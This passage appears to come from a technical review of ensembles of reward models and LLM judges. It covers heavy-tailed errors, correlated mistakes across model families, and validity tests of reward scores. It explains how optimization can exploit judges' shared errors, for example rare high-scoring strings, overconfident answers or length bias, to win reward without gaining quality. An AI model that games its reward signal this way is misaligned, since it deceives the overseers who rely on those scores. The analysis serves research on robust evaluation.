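When errors are heavy-tailed, selecting for very high scores can fail to improve quality. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, so a few cases are far larger than the rest, as with personal wealth. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers accepting only answers whose scores exceed a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, raising the threshold eventually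 returns expected quality to the average for all answers. Enormous scores then almost always result from enormous errors and give no information about quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold instead raises expected quality without limit.

A judge with a rare fault shows how this happens. Suppose the judge scores every answer perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 contains some odd string of text that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score. Any such answer wins, and its quality is merely average:

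| Answers to choose from | Chance that none triggers the fault | Quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | about 0 |

Quality rises and then falls, although the errors are independent of quality and the language model never changes.

Suppose five judges have faults of this kind, each with different triggers, so that their errors are completely uncorrelated. Averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a fifth, in line with the formula. But there are now five times as many triggers, and a fault in one judge still adds between 2 and 200 points to the average. With 100 answers, the chance that none triggers a fault falls to 61 percent, and the quality of the chosen answer falls from 2.27 to about 1.5. Choosing by the ensemble's average therefore works worse than choosing by a single judge's score.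 Taking the minimum or the median solves the problem almost completely, since one judge's fault affects neither.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a language model can raise its average reward without limit while its KL distance from the starting model approaches zero. It can do this by answering normally nearly all the time and very rarely producing an answer with an extreme score. They suspect that training under a limit on KL distance would make such exploits more severe and allow ordinary quality to decline, because that raises the reward most for a given distance. Capping the reward prevents this particular failure.

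The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed little sign of heavy tails. Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama. A smaller reward model did the same for random strings, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of answers would take 13 units of KL distance, and this would raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

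These tests cover two reward models and measure total scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues say that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. But their reassuring result about light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they say is probably not true of real errors. For example, Dai and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar wording, so the models' errors depend on the answer.

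Reinforcement learning can also make the judges' errors more correlated, because it changes which answers the language model writes. Suppose 1 percent of answers claim more certainty than the evidence supports, and five judges all overrate those answers by 3 points. Each judge also has its own independent error, with a variance of 1. At the start, the shared error adds little variance because overconfident answers are rare. The correlation between the judges' errors is only .08, and the five judges are equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. When training has made half of all answers overconfident, the correlation is .69 and the five judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones.

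When 99 percent of answers are overconfident, the correlation falls back to .08, because the fault now raises nearly every score and so creates little difference between answers. If overconfident answers are also a point worse than the rest, average quality has fallen by about 1 point since the start, while the average score has risen by about 2. An engineer who measured the correlation before and after training would have found it reassuringly low both times.

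### Uncorrelated pairs that fail together

A correlation describes two judges at a time, but a panel can also fail in ways that no pair reveals. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint, gives an example with three judges. Each is wrong half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated, so any two are wrong together a quarter of the time. These facts do not determine how often all three are wrong:

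| Pattern of errors | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Always an even number of errors | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Always an odd number of errors | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the even pattern, two judges are wrong at random, and the third is wrong whenever exactly one of them is. In the odd pattern, the third is wrong whenever the other two are both right or both wrong. In both patterns, knowing whether one judge is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is, but whether two judges are wrong determines whether the third is.

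Suppose the judges have to approve or reject bad answers. A majority rule approves a bad answer when at least two judges are wrong. The minimum rule approves it only when all three are:

| Pattern of errors | Bad answers approved by majority | Bad answers approved under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always an even number of errors | 75% | 0% |
| Always an odd number of errors | 25% | 25% |

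The majority errs more often than any single judge under the even pattern, but half as often under the odd one. The minimum rule accepts no bad answers under the even pattern, but under the odd one it accepts as many as the majority does. So uncorrelated errors do not guarantee that voting helps or that unanimous approval is strong evidence that an answer is good. If the judges' errors on good answers follow the same patterns, the minimum rule also rejects 75 percent of those answers under the even pattern and all of them under the odd one.

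Even accurate judges whose errors are uncorrelated in pairs can all be wrong together more often than independent judges would be. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10 percent of bad answers, and every pair is uncorrelated and so wrong together on 1 percent. If the judges were fully independent, all three would be wrong on 0.1 percent. But the pairwise figures allow any value from 0 to 1 percent. At the upper end, whenever two judges are wrong the third is too, and bad answers get past all three ten times as often as they would if the judges were independent. An optimizer that learned to write those answers would then get past all three every time.

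### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

The joint failure rate is the share of cases in which every measure in a set is wrong. Chen measured it for 67 language models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that all 67 had answered, a joint failure rate of .052.

Chen compared this with the prediction of a Gaussian copula, a statistical model, based on the pairwise figures. The copula assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and answers wrongly when that score falls below a threshold. The thresholds match each model's error rate, and the correlations between hidden scores match how often each pair of models is wrong together. The predicted joint failure rate was .023, or about 8 questions instead of 17.

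The likely reason is that every model fails on the same few problems. If they all fail on 5 percent of problems, the joint failure rate can't drop below 5 percent, however large the panel is. Under the Gaussian copula, the predicted rate keeps falling toward zero as models are added. The gap between the observed and predicted rates should therefore grow with the size of the panel, and Chen found that it did. In a simpler calculation that used one average correlation, the observed rate matched the prediction for two models and was about 2.5 times the prediction for 67 models.

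Such predictions depend heavily on which correlation is used. If we mark each answer 1 for wrong and 0 for right, the marks of two models correlate .53 on average. Treating this as the correlation between the hidden scores gives a predicted joint failure rate of .0016, which would make the observed rate look 32 times too high. The correct average for the hidden scores is .78. It is higher because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information, which lowers the correlation. Chen says an earlier version of the analysis confused the two correlations.

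The joint failure rate is based on only 17 cases, and its 95 percent interval runs from .030 to .081. The prediction is also uncertain because the pairwise correlations were not quite consistent with one another. Adjusting them lowered their average from .78 to .74, which exaggerates the gap between the predicted and observed rates. An error in a problem's official answer would make every model appear wrong at once. Chen guarded against this in a separate programming test by keeping only problems whose accepted solution passed the grader. In that test, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 problems, again more often than predicted, though the number of cases is even smaller.

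Joint failure also depended on the form of the question. At least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA set. Chen then removed the answer options and gave the questions to 18 models, with a panel of five language models grading the replies. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. That count rose to 19 if all five graders had to accept an answer, and fell to 3 if one was enough. Guessing probably explains much of the difference between the two formats, because with 52 models and four options, at least one model is likely to guess right.

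These models were answering questions, not scoring answers, and models that all get a problem wrong may give different wrong answers. An ensemble of reward models fails jointly when every member scores the worse of two answers higher. The mean, median and minimum scores are then all higher for the worse answer. A disagreement penalty can sometimes reverse the ranking, but only if the members disagree more about the worse answer than about the better one.

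Chen's results also show that accuracy matters as well as correlation. Across all 455 possible sets of three models from a pool of 15, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the set on difficult questions. This was because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Different models of similar accuracy did better than repeated answers from the single best model, by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was .42 for the different models and .80 for the repeated answers. As in the best-of-100 example, a lower correlation helped even though it was far from zero.

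### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

The formula for the effective number of judges uses the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores. Good judges give similar scores because they all respond to quality. Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also a preprint, that we cannot separate quality from shared error from the scores alone.

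The proof takes one step. Choose any amount $h$ that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Add $h$ to the true quality of every answer and subtract it from the shared error:

$$s_i = q + c + e_i = (q + h) + (c - h) + e_i$$

A large collection of scores from many judges fits two quite different accounts of which answers are good. Every score is the same under both accounts, and so are the average, the disagreement between judges and every correlation between their scores.

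Suppose a panel gives answer A an average score of 7 and answer B an average of 5:

| | Average score | Quality, if the judges are right | Quality, if they share an error | Shared error in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 7 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Answer B | 5 | 5 | 7 | −2 |

In one account A is better, and in the other B is. Factor analysts met a similar problem with the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

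Disagreement among the judges measures only their own errors. On the assumptions used for the variance formula, and if no judge is systematically harsher than another on a given prompt, the expected variance of the $m$ judges' scores for an answer is

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{m-1}{m}$$

Adding this to the variance of the average error gives exactly $\sigma^2$. With five judges and a $\sigma^2$ of 1, raising the correlation from 0 to .9 reduces disagreement from .80 to .08 and raises the error variance of the average from .20 to .92. If we knew the size of each judge's error, low disagreement would be a warning. But we usually don't, and low disagreement may also mean that all the judges are accurate.

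Researchers can get around the proof in two ways. They can make a possibly wrong assumption about the structure of the errors, or they can compare the judges with an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab show that if the outside measure has random errors, these look like an error that all the judges share, because every judge is compared with the same number. In a simulation where the ensemble's true error variance was .625, comparing it with one outside measure whose noise had a variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63.

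Two outside measures solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. In the simulation, using two such measures returned the estimate to .62. Suitable pairs are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families. The models' rankings of answers correlated .42 on school mathematics problems but −.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must have been a poor guide to quality there.

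### How much error a search can find

Knowing the variance of an ensemble's error also makes it possible to limit the damage from best-of-*n*. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the average error $\bar u$ is centered on zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, then

$$\text{expected overstatement} \le \sqrt{2v\log n}$$

The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best of the $n$ answers, is at most twice this amount.

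The bound grows slowly with the number of answers. Squaring the number, from 100 to 10,000, raises the bound by 41 percent, and halving the error variance would exactly offset that increase. In the best-of-100 example, the bound is 3.03 for one judge, whose actual overstatement is 1.77, and 2.35 for five judges with a correlation of .5, whose actual overstatement is 1.19. Because the bound is well above the actual overstatement, it is useful mainly for showing how correlation and search trade off, since doubling the shared part of the error can undo the benefit of searching less.

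The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay centered on zero and light-tailed given everything observed so far. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training can break this condition by moving the language model toward answers that the judges score unreliably. The overconfident answers in the earlier example break it because their errors average 3 points instead of zero.

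Their tests on real reward models found modest benefits. One test compared single judges with a panel of four judges from three model families, and measured quality with a held-out reward model. The panel's effective number of judges was about 1.5 for each of two language models, which corresponds to an error correlation of about .55. With the panel, overstatement for the best of 32 answers fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, as expected from the best-of-100 example. The use of a single outside measure may have inflated the shared error, and the test did not separate the effect of adding judges from the effect of which judges were added.

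The test on school mathematics problems with known answers avoided both difficulties. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges and compared them on the same answers. The full panel chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement by 0.11 points (0.08 to 0.14), which was a clearer effect.

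About 37 percent of the 120 test problems had a correct solution among the 32 candidates, but selecting by the panel's average score found one for only 10 percent. Taking the minimum score, penalizing disagreement and weighting the judges by their estimated errors each solved one more problem than averaging did, a difference well within chance. Because the test covered only one task, its results don't establish a general ranking of the rules.

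Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee that engineers could use. Their method estimates the variance of an ensemble's error from pairs of answers, then calculates an upper limit on how much quality a search could lose. With 80 pairs of answers to the mathematics problems, every limit was as large as the whole range of possible scores. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

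## How often different language models make the same mistakes

Engineers cannot detect shared error from the judges' scores alone, so many try to avoid it by choosing judges from different companies. They hope that models built by separate teams will make different mistakes. Some software engineers had the same hope in the 1980s when they proposed N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the output that most versions produce is treated as correct.

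Multiversion programming assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of a program written separately by people at two universities. Each version ran a million tests, according to Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, though only for the problem they had used. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. A similar question now is whether language models built by different companies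 make mistakes independently.

### Nine judges from seven model families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested two models from OpenAI, two from Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek as judges. In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "A man is playing a guitar" contradicts "nobody is playing an instrument" but neither implies nor contradicts "the man is famous." In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations.

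Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The test used 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares from the items on which people agreed most, least and in between. Kohli then marked every judge right or wrong on every item and put the average correlation between judges' errors into the effective-number formula:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
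| Average correlation of errors | .391 | .354 | .328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Best single judge, % correct | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Majority vote of nine, % correct | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Prediction for independent judges, % correct | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

The nine judges were therefore worth between two and three independent ones. On MNLI, the main dataset, five judges were already worth 1.96 independent ones, and adding more with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to .456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent.

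### What independent judges would have scored

To predict how independent judges would do, Kohli first measured how often each judge gave each possible label for each correct label, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated every item 10,000 times, drawing each judge's vote at random from that judge's frequencies, independently of the other votes, and taking the majority. The simulation preserves each judge's pattern of errors but removes any tendency for judges to err together beyond what those frequencies produce.

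A rough calculation shows why the prediction is so high. The nine judges were right on 67.5 percent of MNLI items on average. If nine independent judges were each right that often and split their wrong votes evenly between the other two labels, the correct label would get the most votes about 94 percent of the time, because the wrong votes would rarely gather on one label.

The real panel fell 22 points short of this. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while Kohli expected fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 items, all nine chose the same wrong label. If each judge had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have matched only 0.4 percent of the time. A unanimous verdict was wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

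Kohli groups items into three levels of human disagreement to account for some items being harder than others. These levels explained only 7 percent of the shortfall on MNLI, and using ten levels explained 13.5 percent. However, human disagreement measures difficulty for people, so a sentence that people find easy but every model misreads adds to the unexplained part. This is the right way to count it for someone relying on the panel, because the panel fails on that sentence whatever the cause.

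Kohli also tried weighting the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI. This was a weak test, because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64 to 72 percent, so the weights were nearly equal. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

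### How many people a panel is worth

Kohli simulated ten human annotators by drawing labels at random from each item's 100 labels, and put their effective number at 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. For nine annotators, the formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, still 1.6 to 2.5 times the figures for the models.

This comparison favors people, because the same 100 people define the correct answer. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct label, and a model that reads the sentence properly is scored as wrong. The human figures therefore cannot include an error that most of the 100 people share.

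In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three datasets but compared the models' votes with the full split of human labels instead of only the majority label. If 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent another and 10 percent the third, a panel whose votes split the same way has no error. They calculated that the votes of 32 models came as close to the full human split as 2.3 randomly drawn human labels would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. They projected that doubling the panel to 64 models would add only about 0.1 of a human label.

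The 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes by Kohli's right-or-wrong measure, no more than Kohli's nine models were. Li and colleagues also measured how varied the models' errors were, and by that measure the panels matched 4.2 to 6.5 people. But they show that a panel's errors can become more varied while its average moves further from how people were split, so the lower figures are a better guide to accuracy.

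### Different companies, same wrong option

Models from the same company share slightly more errors in Kohli's data. The OpenAI pair had an error correlation of .437 on MNLI and the Meta pair .435, while pairs from different families averaged .389. But the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was .603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, below the 2.09 average for all possible sets of seven.

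Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent.

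Random choice is a low baseline, because test writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, and two students who had never met might pick the same one. The figures therefore don't prove that the models learned a mistake from a common source, but a shared mistake can make a panel vote for the wrong answer whatever its cause.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what predicts this agreement. On Helm, agreement was only 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, but about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same rise in accuracy added 5. Choosing models from different companies and with different architectures therefore helps, but how much depends on which models are available.

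Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and a model from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Putting both on a panel of judges to add diversity would in effect count one judge twice.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including newer ones, 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. How surprising this is depends on how they calculated it, which they do not spell out. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time, but the most common wrong option would get two thirds of their choices on average.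 If only one model is wrong, its option automatically gets 100 percent.

### Why better models may share more errors

Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

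where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 64 percent and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent, for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If the two actually agree on 80 percent of questions, $\kappa$ is .42. Goel and colleagues use the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice, so a model that barely prefers an option differs from one that is sure of it.

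They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Using a different kind of network did not seem to be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they measured similarity across all answers, including correct ones, so accurate models would have grouped together even if their mistakes had been unrelated. The adjustment in $\kappa$ is meant to remove this effect.

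If the best models are too alike, a panel may do better with some weaker ones. Li and colleagues searched their 32 models for panels of five and seven, starting with the most accurate models and replacing at most two. In every case they found a panel that was more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and more varied in its errors. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The gains in accuracy are small, and the search needs items with known answers, but it selects judges by the errors they make rather than by their developer.

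### The average member and the best member

A well-known earlier result seems to contradict Kohli's. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, then a leading large model, with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. In three tests, the judges saw a question, a reference answer and a language model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The scores for these tests measure agreement with human judges, corrected for chance. In a fourth test, the score is the correlation between a judge's ranking of language models and the ranking from users' votes.

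| Test | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | .627 | .736 | .749 | .763 |
| TriviaQA | .841 | .885 | .902 | .906 |
| HotpotQA | .830 | .840 | .873 | .867 |
| Ranking of models | .817 | .861 | .883 | .917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time and cost less than a seventh as much to run. On Natural Questions, though, about four fifths of its lead came from its members being better judges individually. They scored .109 higher than GPT-4 on average, and combining the three added another .027. GPT-4's instructions were part of the reason it did badly, since telling it not to overthink raised its score to .725.

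Verga and colleagues report every panel member's score, although Kohli says they compared their panel with the average judge. The panel beat its best member by small margins in three of the four tests and lost narrowly in the other. On MNLI, Kohli's panel beat its average member by 4.5 points and its best by 0.2. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 74.6 percent for the average model and 90.5 percent for the best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models.

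The same vote can therefore look like a clear success or a failure, depending on whether it is compared with the average judge or the best one. The average is the right comparison for an engineer who would otherwise pick a judge at random, and the panels beat it in all these tests. But if the engineer already knows which judge is best, adding the others can make the results worse. Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for the fact that the majority did worse than the best model, but unequal ability matters too, since Command R was right on only 58 percent of questions and its vote counted as much as the best model's.

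Finding the best judge on a panel requires labeled items, but an engineer with a few hundred of them can often find a judge that beats the panel. The highest of nine scores exaggerates how good that judge is, because the winner has usually had some luck. With 1,000 items, one judge's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so on MNLI we can't tell whether the panel or the best judge was better. On SNLI, the best judge's lead of 6.5 points is too large to be mostly luck. Even with 400 labeled items, the standard error of that lead would be at most about 2.8 points, unless the panel and the judge tended to err on different items.

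The best judge for one task may not be the best for another. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI and RewardBench. In Verga and colleagues' tests, Haiku was the best panel member on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Command R was the best on TriviaQA. Their panel also reduced the bias of individual judges, each of which favored its own answers on one set of questions. The differences between the panel's scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. Panels are most useful when engineers have no labels for a new task, or when the judges favor different answers.

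### Whether the labels are wrong

Some of the shared errors in these studies probably come from faulty questions or answer keys. All 15 models failed five Colombian questions. According to Manrique and colleagues, one required a document that the models were not given, one was ambiguous and one depended on a disputed doctrine. Another question, which only one model got right, had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)."

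Wrong answer keys also distort comparisons between weak and strong models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and both a weak pair of models and a strong pair give the true answers to those questions. Each pair is then marked as making the same 20 mistakes. Suppose also that the models in each pair choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both really get wrong. If the weak pair has 300 such questions, it appears to agree on 120 of 320 errors, or 38 percent. If the strong pair has only 30, it appears to agree on 30 of 50, or 60 percent, although its real mistakes are no more alike. Wrong keys could therefore produce part of the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors.

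In Kohli's MNLI data, 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's answer, so many of these "errors" were respectable minority views. Such disagreement among people also makes the predicted 94 percent hard to treat as a realistic goal.

Doubtful labels do not explain most of the dependence. When Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. On RewardBench, whose correct answers don't depend on a vote, it was 1.99. Li and colleagues also found low figures when they compared against the full human split, and Chen found excess joint failures even on programming problems with verified solutions.

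### From test items to optimized answers

All these studies use fixed questions or answers that nobody had optimized to fool the judges. Most of them ask models to answer questions or classify sentences, not to score essays or advice. An effective number of 2.2 on MNLI therefore does not estimate how well nine reward models would resist exploitation during reinforcement learning.

A search over many answers could still exploit the errors that all the judges share. Suppose a panel of nine judges approves an answer only when all nine do, and a bad answer has a 5.1 percent chance of passing, the share of MNLI items on which all nine were wrong. If a language model writes 32 bad answers and each passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one passes is 81 percent. If the nine judges' errors were independent and each judge were wrong 32.5 percent of the time, that chance would be about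 0.1 percent.

Optimization can make judges disagree more, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' training runs, or lead most of them to accept the same stock phrases, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. An engineer cannot predict from errors on fixed items which of these will happen.

The model being trained may also share the judges' mistakes. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this overrated less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice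 versions of the questions, at 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for the models' accuracy. The researchers could not show that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. The pattern also appeared with models from outside the judge's own family, so choosing judges from other companies may not remove it.

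## Whether agreement between reward models shows that they are right

When several reward models give an answer the same high score, engineers may conclude that the answer is good. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to test this kind of conclusion, and engineers can apply it to reward models. The traits are qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and the methods are ways of producing a score. Engineers calculate the correlations across a large set of answers instead of a group of people.

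### Repeats of one method

Deciding which scores come from different methods is hard. A finished reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the answers twice doesn't test its reliability. The nearest equivalent to giving a test twice is to train the reward model again with another random seed, as in a fine-tune ensemble. The ensemble's members are therefore repeats of one method, and their agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity.

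Campbell and Fiske thought that reliability and validity differ by degree. They considered the correlation between two halves of a test slightly closer to a measure of validity than the correlation between two sittings of the same test, because the halves contain different questions. The correlation between dissimilar subtests is closer still, but they would probably have called it reliability too. Reward models with separately pretrained bases resemble the two halves of a test, since each base learned from its own sample of one text collection. Reward models from different families that learned from the same human comparisons resemble dissimilar subtests. On this reading, agreement even among models from several families mostly measures reliability if they all learned from the same people's choices.

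### An invented matrix

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose engineers train one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score factual accuracy, and train each of them twice with different seeds. In every score, 81 percent of the variance comes from the answer's length, 9 percent from the quality the model should be scoring, and 10 percent from the seed. True helpfulness and true accuracy correlate .30, and neither is related to length. Experts with plenty of time and reference books score the same answers. The right quality accounts for 64 percent of the variance in their scores, and length for none. These assumptions give the following correlations, with those for the same quality in bold:

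| | Seed 1: helpful | Seed 1: accurate | Seed 2: helpful | Seed 2: accurate | Experts: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1: accurate | .84 | | | | |
| Seed 2: helpful | **.90** | .84 | | | |
| Seed 2: accurate | .84 | **.90** | .84 | | |
| Experts: helpful | **.24** | .07 | **.24** | .07 | |
| Experts: accurate | .07 | **.24** | .07 | **.24** | .19 |

Someone who counted the two seeds as two methods would read the .90s as validity values. They are high, and they exceed every .84, so the reward models would pass the first three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. (With only two qualities, the fourth has too little to compare.)

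If the .90 correlations are reliabilities, the .24 correlations are the validity values. These are far below the .84 correlation between scores for different qualities from the same method, so the reward models fail the third criterion. The helpfulness score predicts the accuracy score much better than it predicts experts' judgments of helpfulness. Length is method variance here because it affects every score the reward models produce, whatever quality the score is meant to measure.

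Suppose the engineers now subtract the part of each score that length predicts. Agreement between the two seeds on helpfulness falls from .90 to .47, while agreement with the experts rises from .24 to .55. An engineer who chose between the original and corrected scores by how well the seeds agreed would choose the original scores, even though they measure helpfulness less well.

In real answers, length is partly related to quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since a thorough explanation with evidence is usually longer than a vague one and people tend to rate it higher. Subtracting everything that length predicts would therefore also remove some real quality.

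### Length bias in real reward models

One way around this problem is to hold correctness fixed and vary only the length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with grade-school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*. They used three solutions to each problem: an incorrect one (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one as often with the padding as without it.

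All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested failed this test, but not all in the same direction. An older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, did no better than chance when the solutions were short but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. The researchers connect this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

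A panel that mixed the older reward model with the newer ones might cancel some length error, because their errors have opposite signs. It would not cancel the preference for confident answers. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it opened with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer contained such an admission, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The five came from three developers and used Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa as bases, so reward models can share a bias even when their developers and base models differ.

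Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by changing the features from which a reward model computes its score. They averaged the features of the padded solutions and of the short ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $p$ with length 1. They then removed the part of each answer's features $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This closed much of the gap between padded and short solutions without reducing the reward models' overall accuracy, and the same method reduced the bias against uncertainty. It worked poorly for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and for a preference for the style of particular language models, which no single direction captures well. Removing method variance this way also requires somebody to have identified the bias first.

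### Matrices for automatic scores

In 2023, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to automatic scores for text. They used summaries of news articles by 17 systems. Three experts had rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. G-Eval, a method that prompts a language model to grade each quality, supplied two more sets of scores, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. These are averages of the correlations that Xiao and colleagues report:

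| Scores compared | Same quality | Different qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with GPT-4 | .68 | .63 |
| Experts with GPT-3.5 | .60 | .57 |
| GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 | .59 | .56 |
| GPT-4 with itself | – | .71 |
| GPT-3.5 with itself | – | .73 |
| Experts with themselves | – | .52 |

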